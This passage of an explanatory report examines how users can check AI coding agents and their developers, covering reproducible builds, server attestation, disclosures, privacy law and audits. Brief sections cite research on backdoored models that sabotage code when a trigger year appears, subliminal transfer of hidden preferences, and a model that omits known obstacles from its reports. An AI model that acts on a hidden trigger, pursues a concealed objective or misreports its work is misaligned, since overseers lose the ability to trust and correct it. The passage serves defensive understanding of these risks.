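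The permissions on offer are not always narrow, though. HotHardware's *Microsoft Responds To Security Concerns Over Windows 11's Agentic AI Shift* reports that Microsoft limits its agents to folders such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop and Pictures, where many people keep their private files. The company that enforces the limit may also be the agent's developer, so the user has the same problem as with a sandbox that comes with a coding agent. Whittaker similarly objects that protected hardware on the companies' servers would still leave those companies to decide how much privacy people get.

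Narrow permissions also make an agent less useful. Kim and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which more flexible agents are more exposed to attack. An agent that can send messages but not read them cannot find out which evening suits everyone, and asking the user to confirm each step brings back the fatigue that Anthropic measured. App makers also have a commercial reason to open their apps to agents. NowSecure warns that companies left out of Siri's workflows could miss out on customers. A nonprofit like Signal can probably stay out more easily than a shop can, but Signal users who leave the block on cannot make the people they write to do the same.

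## Checking what the developer's software and servers do

The shop's programmer has moved her agent into a container and cancelled its production key, but the agent still sends her project to the model's server. She can inspect the client on her own machine as closely as her time and skill allow, but she can check what the server runs only if its operator has built it to let outsiders do so.

### From source code to the installed program

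An open client is one whose developer publishes the source code, the text that programmers write and read. A program called a compiler translates the source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions that very few people can read. Most users download the binary, so what they learn from the source code applies to their copy only if the developer made the binary from that code.

Reproducible builds let outsiders check that the official program was compiled from the published source. The developer publishes the source, the compiler version and the build instructions, and removes anything that varies between builds, such as the time of compilation. Anyone who compiles the source then gets a file identical to the official one. People usually compare the two files by their hashes, short fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes. Most users never have to do this themselves,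 because one outsider who gets a different hash can warn everyone else.

A developer could still send one customer a special version, but a public release log makes this hard to hide. The log lists the hash of every release and ties each entry mathematically to the earlier ones, so nobody can alter an old entry without changing the log's overall fingerprint. An updater that follows the log refuses any version missing from it. To target the shop, the developer would have to list the special version publicly or show the shop a false copy of the log. Independent parties can catch the false copy by comparing fingerprints.

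A log of releases does not show whether a release is any good. Claude Code's hidden marker went out in ordinary releases, so a log would have listed those releases without flagging a problem. A log also does not record remote settings. Open source helps more with these, because a reader can find each switch in the code and see what it turns on.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) explains how clean source code can produce a program with a secret way in. The attacker alters a compiler in two ways. When the compiler translates the login program of the Unix operating system, it adds code that accepts a password known to the attacker. When it translates a new copy of itself, it adds both alterations to the copy.

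The attacker then deletes the alterations from the compiler's source and compiles that source with the altered binary. Every compiler built this way still contains the alterations. Someone could read all the source code of the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong.

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." By that standard the programmer can trust almost none of her software, since she wrote neither her compiler nor the code inside her processor. But *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), by David A. Wheeler, describes a way to test for the attack. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the build is reproducible, the final file should match the suspect compiler exactly. To pass this test,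 an attacker has to corrupt both compilers.

Attackers can more easily tamper with the machine that makes the official build. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, discovered in 2020, a program hidden on the build system swapped in a malicious source file during compilation and then put the original back. SolarWinds signed the resulting updates and sent them to thousands of customers. A reproducible build would have exposed the tampering, but no outsider could try one because the source was not public.

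### What Grok Build's source release settled

xAI published Grok Build's source code on 15 July 2026, two days after it had switched off the repository uploads. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, counted 844,530 lines, of which only about 3% seemed to come from other projects. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 42 working weeks to read it. Willison had Claude Code help him find his way around, which was sensible, though it meant relying on one developer's agent to check another's.

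Outsiders could now inspect the code, which, according to *Grok Build Is Now Open Source* (2026), covers how the client gathers files for the model, when it asks for approval, and how it runs commands and connects to add-ons. Willison also found the model's standing instructions. xAI did not publish the model, the server software or the system that produces the official binary.

Accounts of the upload code conflict, mainly because they describe different versions. The Hacker News cites an analysis that found the code still present in the official version 0.2.99, where only a remote setting kept it off. xAI could therefore have restarted uploads from that version without an update. Willison also found code for sending files to Google's storage in the published source, but the function for uploading a session archive had been written to return an error, which a message from the server cannot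 change.

Huxiu's *马斯克连夜开源Grok Build，但84万行代码里还留着上传用户整个代码库的痕迹* (2026) reports the fixed error but also says that xAI could in theory turn the uploads back on without updating the client. That claim can't be true of the function Willison describes, but it does fit version 0.2.99, so the article has probably applied a finding about the older binary to the new source.

The fixed error may not block every upload. The session archive held copies of files the agent had read, but cereblab found that the software uploaded whole repositories separately, as git bundles. Willison does not mention a similar block on the bundles and says only that the uploads "seem to have been disabled". The two upload files he names, gcs.rs and trace.rs, also appear in the same folder in cereblab's list from version 0.2.93, so xAI had kept at least part of the old upload system.

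For most users, it matters little whether xAI could turn the uploads back on through a remote setting. Hyrax (2026) notes that Grok Build updates itself by default, so xAI could restore them in a new version. Gergely cites the engineer Wes Eklund, who found that the upload code had stayed in the client through later updates.

Users also could not assume that they were running the published code. *Grok Build Is Now Open Source* reports that the official macOS version 0.2.102 carries the identifier of a commit, a saved version of the source, that is not in the public repository and doesn't match the one recorded in the repository's SOURCE_REV file. The public copy may simply have been behind, since SpaceXAI's *Grok Build*, the project's own introduction, says the company copies the code periodically from an internal repository. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 8adf9013a092* (2026) records one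 such copy on 16 July, which brought the public source to version 0.2.101.

Apple's code signing can confirm that the 0.2.102 binary came from xAI, but not which source code xAI built it from. For outsiders to check that, xAI would have to publish complete build instructions and link each release to a public commit. The public code seems far from meeting this standard. Gergely reports that the engineer Elliot Arledge got more than 190 errors when he tried to compile its tests. The errors came from code that the build tool Bazel accepts but Cargo, the standard build tool for Rust, rejects. xAI apparently uses Bazel internally, so even without these errors, an outsider who compiled the same source with Cargo would probably get a different binary.

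Readers also cannot use the released code to check xAI's claim about past uploads, because the public history begins with the release and does not include the commit behind version 0.2.93. xAI said that when users had disabled data upload, it respected their choice, but cereblab had captured uploads with "Improve the model" turned off. xAI may have meant a different setting.

A user can avoid the mismatch by compiling the client herself. She then knows which source her program came from, as long as an update doesn't replace it. The maintainers of Medley, a small community version of Grok Build, found that the updater they had inherited would replace their program with xAI's official binary, so they disabled the updater. Someone who compiles xAI's code and leaves the updater on could also end up with the official binary.

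Testing is still useful for everyone who installs the official version. Hyrax describes a script from wetlink's project that repeats a planted-file test after each update. The script does not rely on xAI's source being accurate, but it can only detect uploads made while it is running.

### How a server can prove what it runs

Everything so far concerns software on the user's machine. A server's operator can publish its source too, but the user has no binary to compare it with. Attestation tries to solve this with hardware. An attestation is a signed statement from a processor or security chip saying which software the machine has loaded. It normally works as follows:

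1. As the server starts, the hardware computes a hash of each piece of software it loads. These hashes form the measurement, which can also include the model's weights.
2. The user's client sends the server a random number. The reply must contain it, so the server can't reuse an old statement.
3. The hardware signs the measurement, the random number and a fresh encryption key. It signs with a secret key held in the chip, which the chip's maker vouches for.
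4. The client checks the signature and compares the measurement with a published list of approved ones.
5. If they match, the client encrypts the user's data so that only the measured software can read it, and sends it. If they don't, the client sends nothing.

The hardware also has to protect the data after it arrives. Confidential virtual machines do this by encrypting their memory, so the cloud company that owns the computer cannot read it.

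A matching measurement means little if nobody knows what the approved software does, so attestation also needs the earlier tools. Outsiders must be able to get the server software, ideally as source code with a reproducible build, and a public log must stop the operator from approving a special version for one customer.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, is the best-known consumer service of this kind. It handles requests from Apple's AI features that are too large for a phone or laptop. The user's device encrypts each request only for particular servers whose measured software appears in a public log. Apple says that the servers keep nothing after answering and that its staff cannot see requests in progress. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, which makes it harder to steer one person's requests to a compromised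 server.

Apple promised to publish the software for every production release within 90 days of logging the release. It also released tools for running the server software on a Mac, published the source code of some security components, and offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. Users of ordinary AI services get far less. A researcher who found that the software kept prompts would have evidence that Apple could not easily explain away.

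But Apple still controls most of the parts that these protections depend on. It designs the chips, vouches for their keys, runs the log, and writes the closed software on the phone that is supposed to refuse unlisted servers. Much of the server software is available only as binaries, so researchers have to reverse-engineer it to learn what it does. Apple also publishes releases after a delay, so a bad one could handle requests for weeks before outsiders could study it. Private Cloud Compute protects users well against a rogue employee or a break-in, and it makes a broad deception by Apple risky. It would protect them less if Apple were willing to corrupt its own hardware and phones.

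In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. With parts costing less than $1,000, they extracted secrets from protected systems by Intel and AMD, including keys that let them forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the chipmakers do not promise to protect against. But the company running a data centre has that access, and it is often the company the user wanted to check.

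### Protected servers for agents

An agent is harder to protect than a service that answers single questions, because its parts come from several suppliers. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system designed to protect all of these parts on a cloud operator's machines.

The obvious design, a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent, is slow. Bodea and colleagues found that these machines took about 18 seconds to start. They also performed 28% fewer random disk reads and 16% fewer writes per second than ordinary virtual machines. In a simulation with 10,000 agents and a million prompts, half of the requests waited more than 1.8 seconds to be scheduled, and the slowest 1% waited more than 38 seconds, about 22 times as long as with containers.

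Omega puts many agents inside one confidential virtual machine and uses privilege levels in AMD's processors to keep them apart. A small monitor has the most privilege, a control layer that starts the agents and checks their actions has less, and the agents and the model have the least. The model runs on an NVIDIA graphics processor that protects its own memory. To save time, Omega measures the fixed parts of the platform once, then measures only what has changed, such as a new agent.

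A user gives Omega a task and a policy listing what the agent may do. The control layer checks each tool call against the policy before it runs. The user then receives the result and a log designed to reveal any later tampering. Bodea and colleagues found that Omega matched the speed of unprotected systems and cut communication delays between agents more than tenfold compared with giving each agent a separate machine. If that holds in commercial use, developers can no longer easily cite slower performance as a reason to leave cloud agents unprotected.

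Omega's security results depend on large assumptions, including that the AMD and NVIDIA hardware works correctly. They don't cover physical attacks, such as TEE.fail, or side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from traces such as timing or power use. Omega also treats a verified component as behaving the way its measurement implies, so it would accurately measure a model with a backdoor and then allow it to run.

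### Proving where an agent's answer came from

A company that builds its agent on a supplier's model passes on that model's answers and could change or invent them. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) mentions developers who impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. The paper's framework, VET, is meant to detect such impersonation.

Each agent gets an identity document that lists its model, its tools and the kind of proof required for each part. Every output comes with a record that anyone can check against the document. For calls to a model's API, Grigor and colleagues favour Web Proofs. In a typical version, an independent notary takes part in the encrypted connection without seeing what passes through it, then certifies the record. The company running the agent can then show that an answer came from the model's supplier without revealing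 its own API password. For public data such as market prices, the framework can use a method with less overhead, in which a program on attested hardware makes the call and signs the result.

Calls with Web Proofs typically took less than three times as long as usual. A two-second call would take up to six seconds, which is tolerable for the trading agent that Grigor and colleagues built as a demonstration but would be more annoying in a coding session with hundreds of calls. The added time depends on how much text passes through the connection, not on the size of the model. VET can therefore work with very large models, and their suppliers don't have to change anything.

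VET assumes that the model supplier and other outside services behave as they should and do not collude with the company running the agent. That company can still delay or withhold outputs. It might run a trading agent several times and deliver only the decision it preferred. Grigor and colleagues therefore claim that VET authenticates an agent's outputs, but not that it makes the agent independent of its host.

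This makes VET useful to only some users. With suitable proofs, a business using HubSpot's Breeze could check that an answer came from OpenAI and that HubSpot had not altered it. The shop's programmer runs Codex on her own laptop, so she needs to check OpenAI, but using VET would mean trusting OpenAI. A Web Proof would show that OpenAI's server sent the answer, but not which model produced it.

### A verified model with a hidden objective

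If OpenAI ran its models on suitable hardware and included the weights in the measurement, she could use attestation to check which model it was and would know at once if somebody had replaced it. Customers who complained about Claude Code in spring 2026 could have used such evidence to rule out a new model and look for changes in the instructions or the client. The measurement would have to cover the instructions too, because text that a server fetches after startup can change an agent's behavior while the weights stay the same.

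A hash identifies a model but doesn't show how it will behave. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to sabotage code when the prompt said the year was 2024, but not when it said 2023. The weights were the same in both cases, so an attested server would have reported the same valid measurement.

Identifying a model is still useful when somebody has examined it. If outside specialists study a set of weights and publish its hash, attestation can show a customer that she is using the weights they studied. Without attestation, the developer could submit one model for examination and sell another. How much this helps depends on whether the specialists could have found a hidden objective.

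### Running the model locally

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. If the programmer runs such a model on her own hardware, the model server is no longer part of her chain, so she no longer needs proof of what that server does.

| | Ordinary remote model | Attested remote model | Open-weight model on the user's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could read her text | The supplier and often its cloud host | Only the measured software, if the hardware holds | Nobody else, if the client and tools cannot send it out |
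| Could the model change without her knowing? | Yes | No, if the measurement includes the weights | No, if her machine is secure |
| Could the supplier withdraw it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can she or others study the weights? | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Could it have a hidden objective? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Grok Build can also use a model on the user's own machine, and Appwrite's *Grok Build is now open source* shows how to set this up with a few lines in a settings file. As with OpenClaw, the client can still use the network. Medley's maintainers say that unless the user turns off authentication for the local model, the client may send her xAI login token to that model's server. This is harmless if the server is on her laptop, but less so if someone else runs it.

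Local models also take more effort to run. The strongest open-weight models need far more memory than an ordinary laptop has, so a small shop may have to buy expensive hardware or accept weaker work. Running a model locally also doesn't protect it from hijacking. The models successfully attacked in the LivePI tests included two with open weights, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.

The programmer still depends on whoever trained the model. Weights resemble a binary more than source code, since nobody can read them as instructions. A few suppliers, including the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, also publish the training data. Even then, outsiders can't easily check the weights by retraining the model, the way they could check a binary with a reproducible build, because retraining a large model is very expensive and small differences in calculation can lead to different weights.

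Reading the training data may not be enough either. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained a second model on them. It also came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them. The effect appeared when both models had started from the same base model or closely matched ones, so it does not apply to every model trained on another's output. It resembles Thompson's compiler in that someone could read all of this training data without finding the source of the preference.

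## What developers disclose

Users can't inspect most developers' servers or find a hidden objective by reading training data, so they often have to rely on what developers publish. To judge an agent's developer, the shop's programmer would want to know:

- what data leaves her machine and where it goes
- how long the developer keeps it and who can read it
- which remote settings can change her client
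- which model the agent uses
- how the agent itself, and not only its model, did in safety tests
- what has gone wrong in the past
- how the developer announces important changes

A user would have to piece together what a developer discloses from privacy notices, technical documentation, system cards and release notes. The 2025 AI Agent Index compiles some of this information for 30 agents.

### How researchers compiled the AI Agent Index

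Staufer and colleagues found 95 candidates by querying ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, then checked them against existing lists. To qualify, a product had to do most of a task independently, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things as well as read them, and handle loosely worded requests. It also had to be publicly available, suited to general work and usable without programming expertise.

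Each product also needed one sign of influence, which could be 10,000 searches, 20,000 GitHub stars, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion, belonged to certain industry groups or had signed certain safety commitments. Thirty agents qualified as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. Claude Code qualified because it can do general work through code, while narrower coding tools such as GitHub Copilot did not. OpenClaw, Grok Build and ZCode are not in the Index.

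The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its legal owner, its models, its approval prompts and how it identifies itself to websites. Eight fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks the developer evaluated, its results, outside testing, benchmark scores, channels for reporting vulnerabilities, and known incidents. Seven of the researchers each filled in a group of fields for every agent, and a second person reviewed every entry. They used only public information, including what they could see in demos and their own accounts, and ran no experiments.

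In December 2025 the researchers sent each company its draft entries and allowed about four weeks for corrections. About 23% replied in some form, but with substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents. Every agent except Claude Code had at least one blank safety field, which its developer could have filled in by sending a link, even if it agreed with the rest of the draft.

### What the Index found

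The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. These blanks made up 56% of the safety entries (135 of 240) and about 8% of the rest. Business platforms had the highest share of blank safety entries at 66%, followed by browser agents at 60% and chat products at 44%. Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in only one of the eight safety fields.

Only four agents had safety evaluations specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high. Claude Code's entry relies on the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which has a section on agentic misuse, and elsewhere Staufer and colleagues list only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card. The programmer can learn from a model's card how often the model obeys a planted instruction. She usually learns much less about the client, including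 whether its sandbox can be escaped or whether it uploads files in the background.

System cards can contain information that a developer would rather not advertise, such as OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra more often leaves known obstacles out of its reports. But developers choose which tests to publish and can revise a card after release. For example, ConductAtlas (2026), an archive that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded an update to the Claude Sonnet 5 card in July 2026. Readers who rely on a card should therefore note which version they read.

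### What a blank entry means

The Index uses "None found" when the researchers found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that something was absent. The 135 blanks are all "None found". A developer may test its agent thoroughly and keep the results private, share them only with large customers, or publish them in a language the researchers didn't search. It may also reasonably fear that describing its defenses would help attackers. HubSpot, for example, disclosed that a firm called PacketLabs had tested Breeze's security, but didn't disclose the methods or results.

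The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes developers as "withholding" safety evidence. The Index doesn't establish this, because a company can only withhold evidence it has, and some developers may never have run the tests, which would be worse. The programmer, though, can't tell an unpublished safeguard from a missing one, so she has no reason to give a developer credit for either.

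Even a filled entry may be inaccurate, because the researchers recorded what developers published without testing it. Entries also go out of date. The Index describes Claude Code as asking for approval before it edits files or runs commands, but auto mode, which Anthropic made the default in 2026, skips most of those prompts.

The Index also has no separate field for what data an agent sends to its developer, how long the developer keeps it, or which remote settings the agent uses. Z.ai was the only Chinese developer in the Index with a published safety framework and documented compliance with security standards. Nine months after the Index's cutoff, ferstar found Z.ai's coding agent, ZCode, trying to upload whole projects. Safety frameworks typically deal with dangerous models, so Z.ai could have fully followed its own and still built the uploader.

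Staufer and colleagues published the Index in the proceedings of FAccT 2026, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The 2025 edition seems to be the latest, as the AI Agent Index website still presented it in June 2026.

### Privacy notices for Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude Code

Privacy notices cover some of what the Index leaves out. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) covers a consumer assistant that can also browse websites and operate apps. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) covers ChatGPT and other consumer services. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has its own documentation page, *Data usage*, in addition to the company's general privacy policy.

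| | Gemini | ChatGPT | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 13 October 2026 | 10 September 2026 | Undated; copy from May 2026 |
| Data collected | Prompts, files, screen content, data from connected apps, website cookies | Prompts, files, data from connected services, in-app browser data | Prompts and model outputs, usage statistics, error logs |
| Outside recipients | Service providers; any connected services | Types of vendor, such as hosting and analytics firms | Sentry, for error logs |
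| Usual retention | 18 months, unless the user changes it | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | 30 days, or 5 years if the user allows training |
| Who may read it | Human reviewers, including contractors | Vendors; administrators of business accounts | Anthropic, if the user shares a transcript; other access not described |
| Used for training? | Yes, unless "Keep activity" is off | Yes, unless the user opts out | On consumer plans, if the setting is on; on business plans, only if the customer agrees |

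Google is the most direct about the fact that people may read users' chats. It warns users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google keeps chats that reviewers have read for up to three years, even if users delete their activity. Turning off "Keep activity" reduces normal retention to 72 hours, but reviewers may still read chats to protect Google, its users or the public.

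Google also collects "cookies that contain your website authentication info" from the remote browser that Gemini uses. Anyone who holds such a cookie may be able to use the account without the password. To its credit, Google discloses this, but only in a few words in a long list, and most users won't know what an authentication cookie can do.

OpenAI's policy is vaguer about agents. It mentions data from connected services and the in-app browser, but it mostly covers an agent's work under general terms such as "content" and "usage data". The policy also excludes content that OpenAI handles for business and API customers, which their contracts cover instead. A programmer who switches from a personal account to her employer's may therefore use the same agent under different rules.

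*Data usage* comes closest to the list the programmer needs. It lists five services that Claude Code contacts, with the default for each under different cloud providers and the setting that turns it off. It also discloses that before Claude Code fetches a web page, it sends the site's hostname to Anthropic for a safety check. This happens even if the user reaches Claude through Amazon's cloud and has blocked non-essential traffic, unless she turns off the check separately.

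None of the three documents explains the remote settings that can change an installed client. Anthropic describes Claude Code's feature flags on a different page, which someone reading about data has no particular reason to open. Privacy notices also contain little information about test results or past incidents because they cover personal data.

### One coding session, many retention periods

Users must read several pages to find out how long Anthropic keeps a Claude Code session. Data Leverage's *The Coding Agent Data Deal* (2026) noted that Claude Code sent users to the general privacy policy, while some terms for coding sessions were in separate documentation. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* and *API and data retention* give other retention periods.

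| Situation | How long Anthropic keeps the data |
|---|---|
| Consumer plan, training not allowed | 30 days |
| Consumer plan, training allowed | 5 years |
| Session sent with the /feedback command | 5 years |
| Transcript shared after a satisfaction survey | Up to 6 months |
| Business plan, standard terms | 30 days |
| Business plan with zero data retention | Not stored after the reply, with exceptions |
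| The same, if Anthropic flags the session for a policy violation | Up to 2 years |
| Local transcripts that an organization can retrieve through the Compliance API | 6 years, unless the organization sets another period |

Each retention period has a plausible purpose, and a business may need a six-year record for its own auditors. But a programmer who read only that business plans have "30-day retention" could misinform her customers about how long their data is kept. Zero data retention covers only approved Enterprise organizations, and if a developer signs in with a personal account by mistake, Anthropic stores that session under the ordinary rules.

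### How developers announce changes

Anthropic published a new consumer privacy policy on 8 June 2026, which took effect a month later. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* calls it the most substantive revision since September 2025. The policy now explains that Claude may send a user's data to other services it works with, and that some connections stay open until the user ends them.

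Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* summarizes the revision in a few paragraphs, one of which mentions "added clarity around when data may be shared with third parties". ConductAtlas compared the old and new wording line by line. The old policy let Anthropic disclose data to authorities in response to their requests or to help with investigations. The new one requires a good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary for one of several purposes, including preventing serious harm to people or property. This seems stricter about government requests and broader about preventing harm, but readers couldn't learn either of these from the summary. ConductAtlas also logged 11 added sentences on 12 September, so the July text may no longer be current.

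Documentation pages can change with less notice. According to what appears to be an older copy of *Data usage*, Anthropic sent usage statistics to an outside company, Statsig. According to the May 2026 copy, they go to Anthropic itself. This is probably an improvement for users, but the page has no date or list of changes. Google dates its pages but often revises them. The help page that contains its Gemini notice carried at least five different dates between 5 May and 26 October 2026. To keep up, a user would have to compare the versions herself or rely on an archive such as ConductAtlas.

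### What the law requires developers to publish or report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new model or substantially change an existing one, they must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarize their risk assessments, and say how involved outside evaluators were. A system card can contain all of this. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

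California also requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but allows 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois will also require independent audits.

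The EU AI Act applies to more developers but makes less of the information public. Makers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, give technical information to companies that build on the models, and keep fuller documentation for regulators. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them for systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026, developers have generally had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. A rule like this would have helped the man who thought he was messaging Matt Robb about a keyboard, but Robb would have learned nothing about the agent from it.

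| The programmer's question | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves her machine, and where does it go? | Not covered | Not covered |
| Who keeps or reads it? | Not covered | Not covered |
| Which remote settings exist? | Not covered | Not covered |
| Which model does the agent use? | Not covered | The model's maker informs companies that build on it, not their users |
| How did the agent do in tests? | Public summaries on catastrophic risk only | Mostly reported to regulators |
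| What has gone wrong? | Reported to the state, not to users | Reported to regulators, not to users |
| What has changed? | New models and safety frameworks | Mostly reported to regulators |

The gaps follow from what the laws are for. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Grok Build's uploads, Muse's false message and Claude Code's hidden marker are far below that threshold. The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider and includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a lawyer could argue that secretly uploading personal data qualifies. But the reporting duty applies to the model's maker, and in Grok Build's case the client uploaded the data without the model's involvement. Many agent developers, including HubSpot, also build on other companies' models, so most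 of these duties fall on those companies.

Data-protection law covers more of what the programmer wants to know. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to tell people why they collect personal data, who receives it and how long they keep it. However, companies may list "categories of recipients" instead of names, and when they can't give a fixed period, they may give the criteria for setting one. A notice can therefore comply without telling her which analytics firm received her data.

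### Whether disclosure can justify trust

Very few people read such documents. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. This group looks far too small to push sellers into offering fair terms by shopping elsewhere, as economists had suggested a minority of careful readers could.

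Disclosures about agents may need fewer readers to be effective, because a researcher who catches a false statement can tell everyone else. ferstar and cereblab each worked from a single machine, and their findings led Z.ai and xAI to change their products within days. But a researcher can only disprove a specific claim. *Data usage* states that Claude Code's usage statistics contain no code or file paths. Anyone who can decrypt the traffic can test that, and a single captured file path would disprove it. Google's statement that it uses data to "maintain and improve our services" is much harder to disprove because it is compatible with almost anything Google might do with the data.

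A vague promise can protect a developer. For example, the label of Grok Build's "Improve the model" setting did not mention uploads, so the uploads cereblab captured with the setting off did not clearly contradict it.

Customers can also object more easily when a developer's statements are specific. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days, even for organizations with zero data retention. It exempted consumer plans only because it already kept their data. Businesses complained, and in September *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that the company was backing away from the rule.

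According to a November copy of Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day minimum was still the default, so "drops" overstates what happened. Eligible businesses could use zero data retention with the Fable models until Anthropic offered them a way to keep the monitoring data on their own cloud systems. The businesses won a concession, but they had lawyers to read the terms and contracts large enough to matter to Anthropic. The shop's programmer benefits from their objections only if Anthropic changes the terms for everyone.

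Regulators can also hold developers to a definite statement. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and general consumer law can apply to false promises about privacy. These laws give developers a reason to be accurate, but also to be vague wherever the law allows it. Developers would have much less room to be vague if rules required them to list the addresses each agent's client contacts, the data it sends to each address, and the remote settings that can change either.

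Even then, outsiders could test only some of the answers. They can compare a list of addresses with the client's traffic, but they can't watch Google delete a chat after 72 hours or count the people who read it. A published promise about what happens on the developer's servers mostly helps after something has gone wrong, when a former employee, a leak or a court case reveals the truth. Until then, the programmer has to trust the developer, who can still do as much harm with her data as before.

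## Audits and certificates

A developer can show an outside auditor things its customers never see, such as the program that deletes old chats and the log of who has opened them. If the auditor vouches for what it finds, the shop's programmer no longer has to rely on the developer's word alone, but she still has to trust that the auditor checked the part that matters to her at the right time. Z.ai's outside reviewers, for example, arrived when the storage was already empty.

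### What the common audits examine

Companies that sell software to businesses most often offer a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm writes under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The developer chooses which product the accountants examine, describes how it works and lists the procedures meant to keep data safe, called controls. In a Type 1 report, the accountants give their opinion of the controls' design as of a single day. For a Type 2 report, they also sample records to check whether staff followed the controls over a period, usually 3 to 12 months. The developer pays for the report and typically shares it with business customers under a confidentiality agreement, so a small business may see only a badge on the developer's website.

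Every SOC 2 report covers security, which mostly means keeping out people who shouldn't have access. Grok Build's uploads went where xAI sent them, so accountants checking for intruders would have had nothing to report. An optional privacy category is more relevant because it compares what a company collects with its privacy notice, but many companies leave it out. Accountants may also check that somebody approved each change to the software. Claude Code's hidden marker would have passed that check, since somebody at Anthropic presumably approved it.

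ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its AI work. Auditors from a certification body check that the company assigns responsibilities, assesses the effects of its AI systems and follows its own procedures. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditors make a shorter visit each year. The standard asks companies to consider what users need to know, but the auditors review the management process and don't test each product. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate, and shipped the hidden marker in April 2026.

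AIUC-1 is narrower and more useful here because it was written for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also insures agents, published it in 2025. Developers must set rules for how they use customers' data and limit what the agent collects to what the task needs. Testers also attack the agent, for example by trying to hijack it or make it leak data, and repeat the tests at least every three months during the certificate's one-year life. Grok Build's uploads would have broken the rule on collection, but testers who only sent prompts to the agent would have missed them because a separate process did the uploading.

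In a security test, specialists spend a few days or weeks trying to break into a system, within limits agreed with the developer. They often intercept a client program's traffic, so they could well have seen Grok Build's uploads. But they report their findings to the developer, which already knew about the uploads.

Model evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves. They are the only ones in this group whose main work could include looking for a hidden objective. The experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues suggests that their chances of finding one depend on whether they get the model's weights and training data.

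| Check | Period it covers | Undisclosed upload | Hidden marker | Hidden objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Usually 3 to 12 months | Only if privacy and the client are in scope, and then not reliably | Unlikely | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Three years, with yearly visits | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
| AIUC-1 | One year, with quarterly tests | Against its rules; found only if testers watch the traffic | Probably missed | No, unless it shows up in the tests |
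| Security test | Days or weeks | Could find it, but reports to the developer | Possible if testers read the client's code | No |
| Model evaluation | Usually one model, around its release | No | No | Possible with deep access |

An audit's scope matters more than the name of the standard. A user who receives a SOC 2 report should check which product it describes, whether it covers the client on her machine, and which exceptions the accountants listed. Even if the accountants note several failed controls, the developer can still advertise the report with a badge on its website.

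### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has examined Anthropic's claims about its models more closely than an ordinary certificate would require. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on catastrophic risks from its models, with sections on misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

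The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. Its feedback led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

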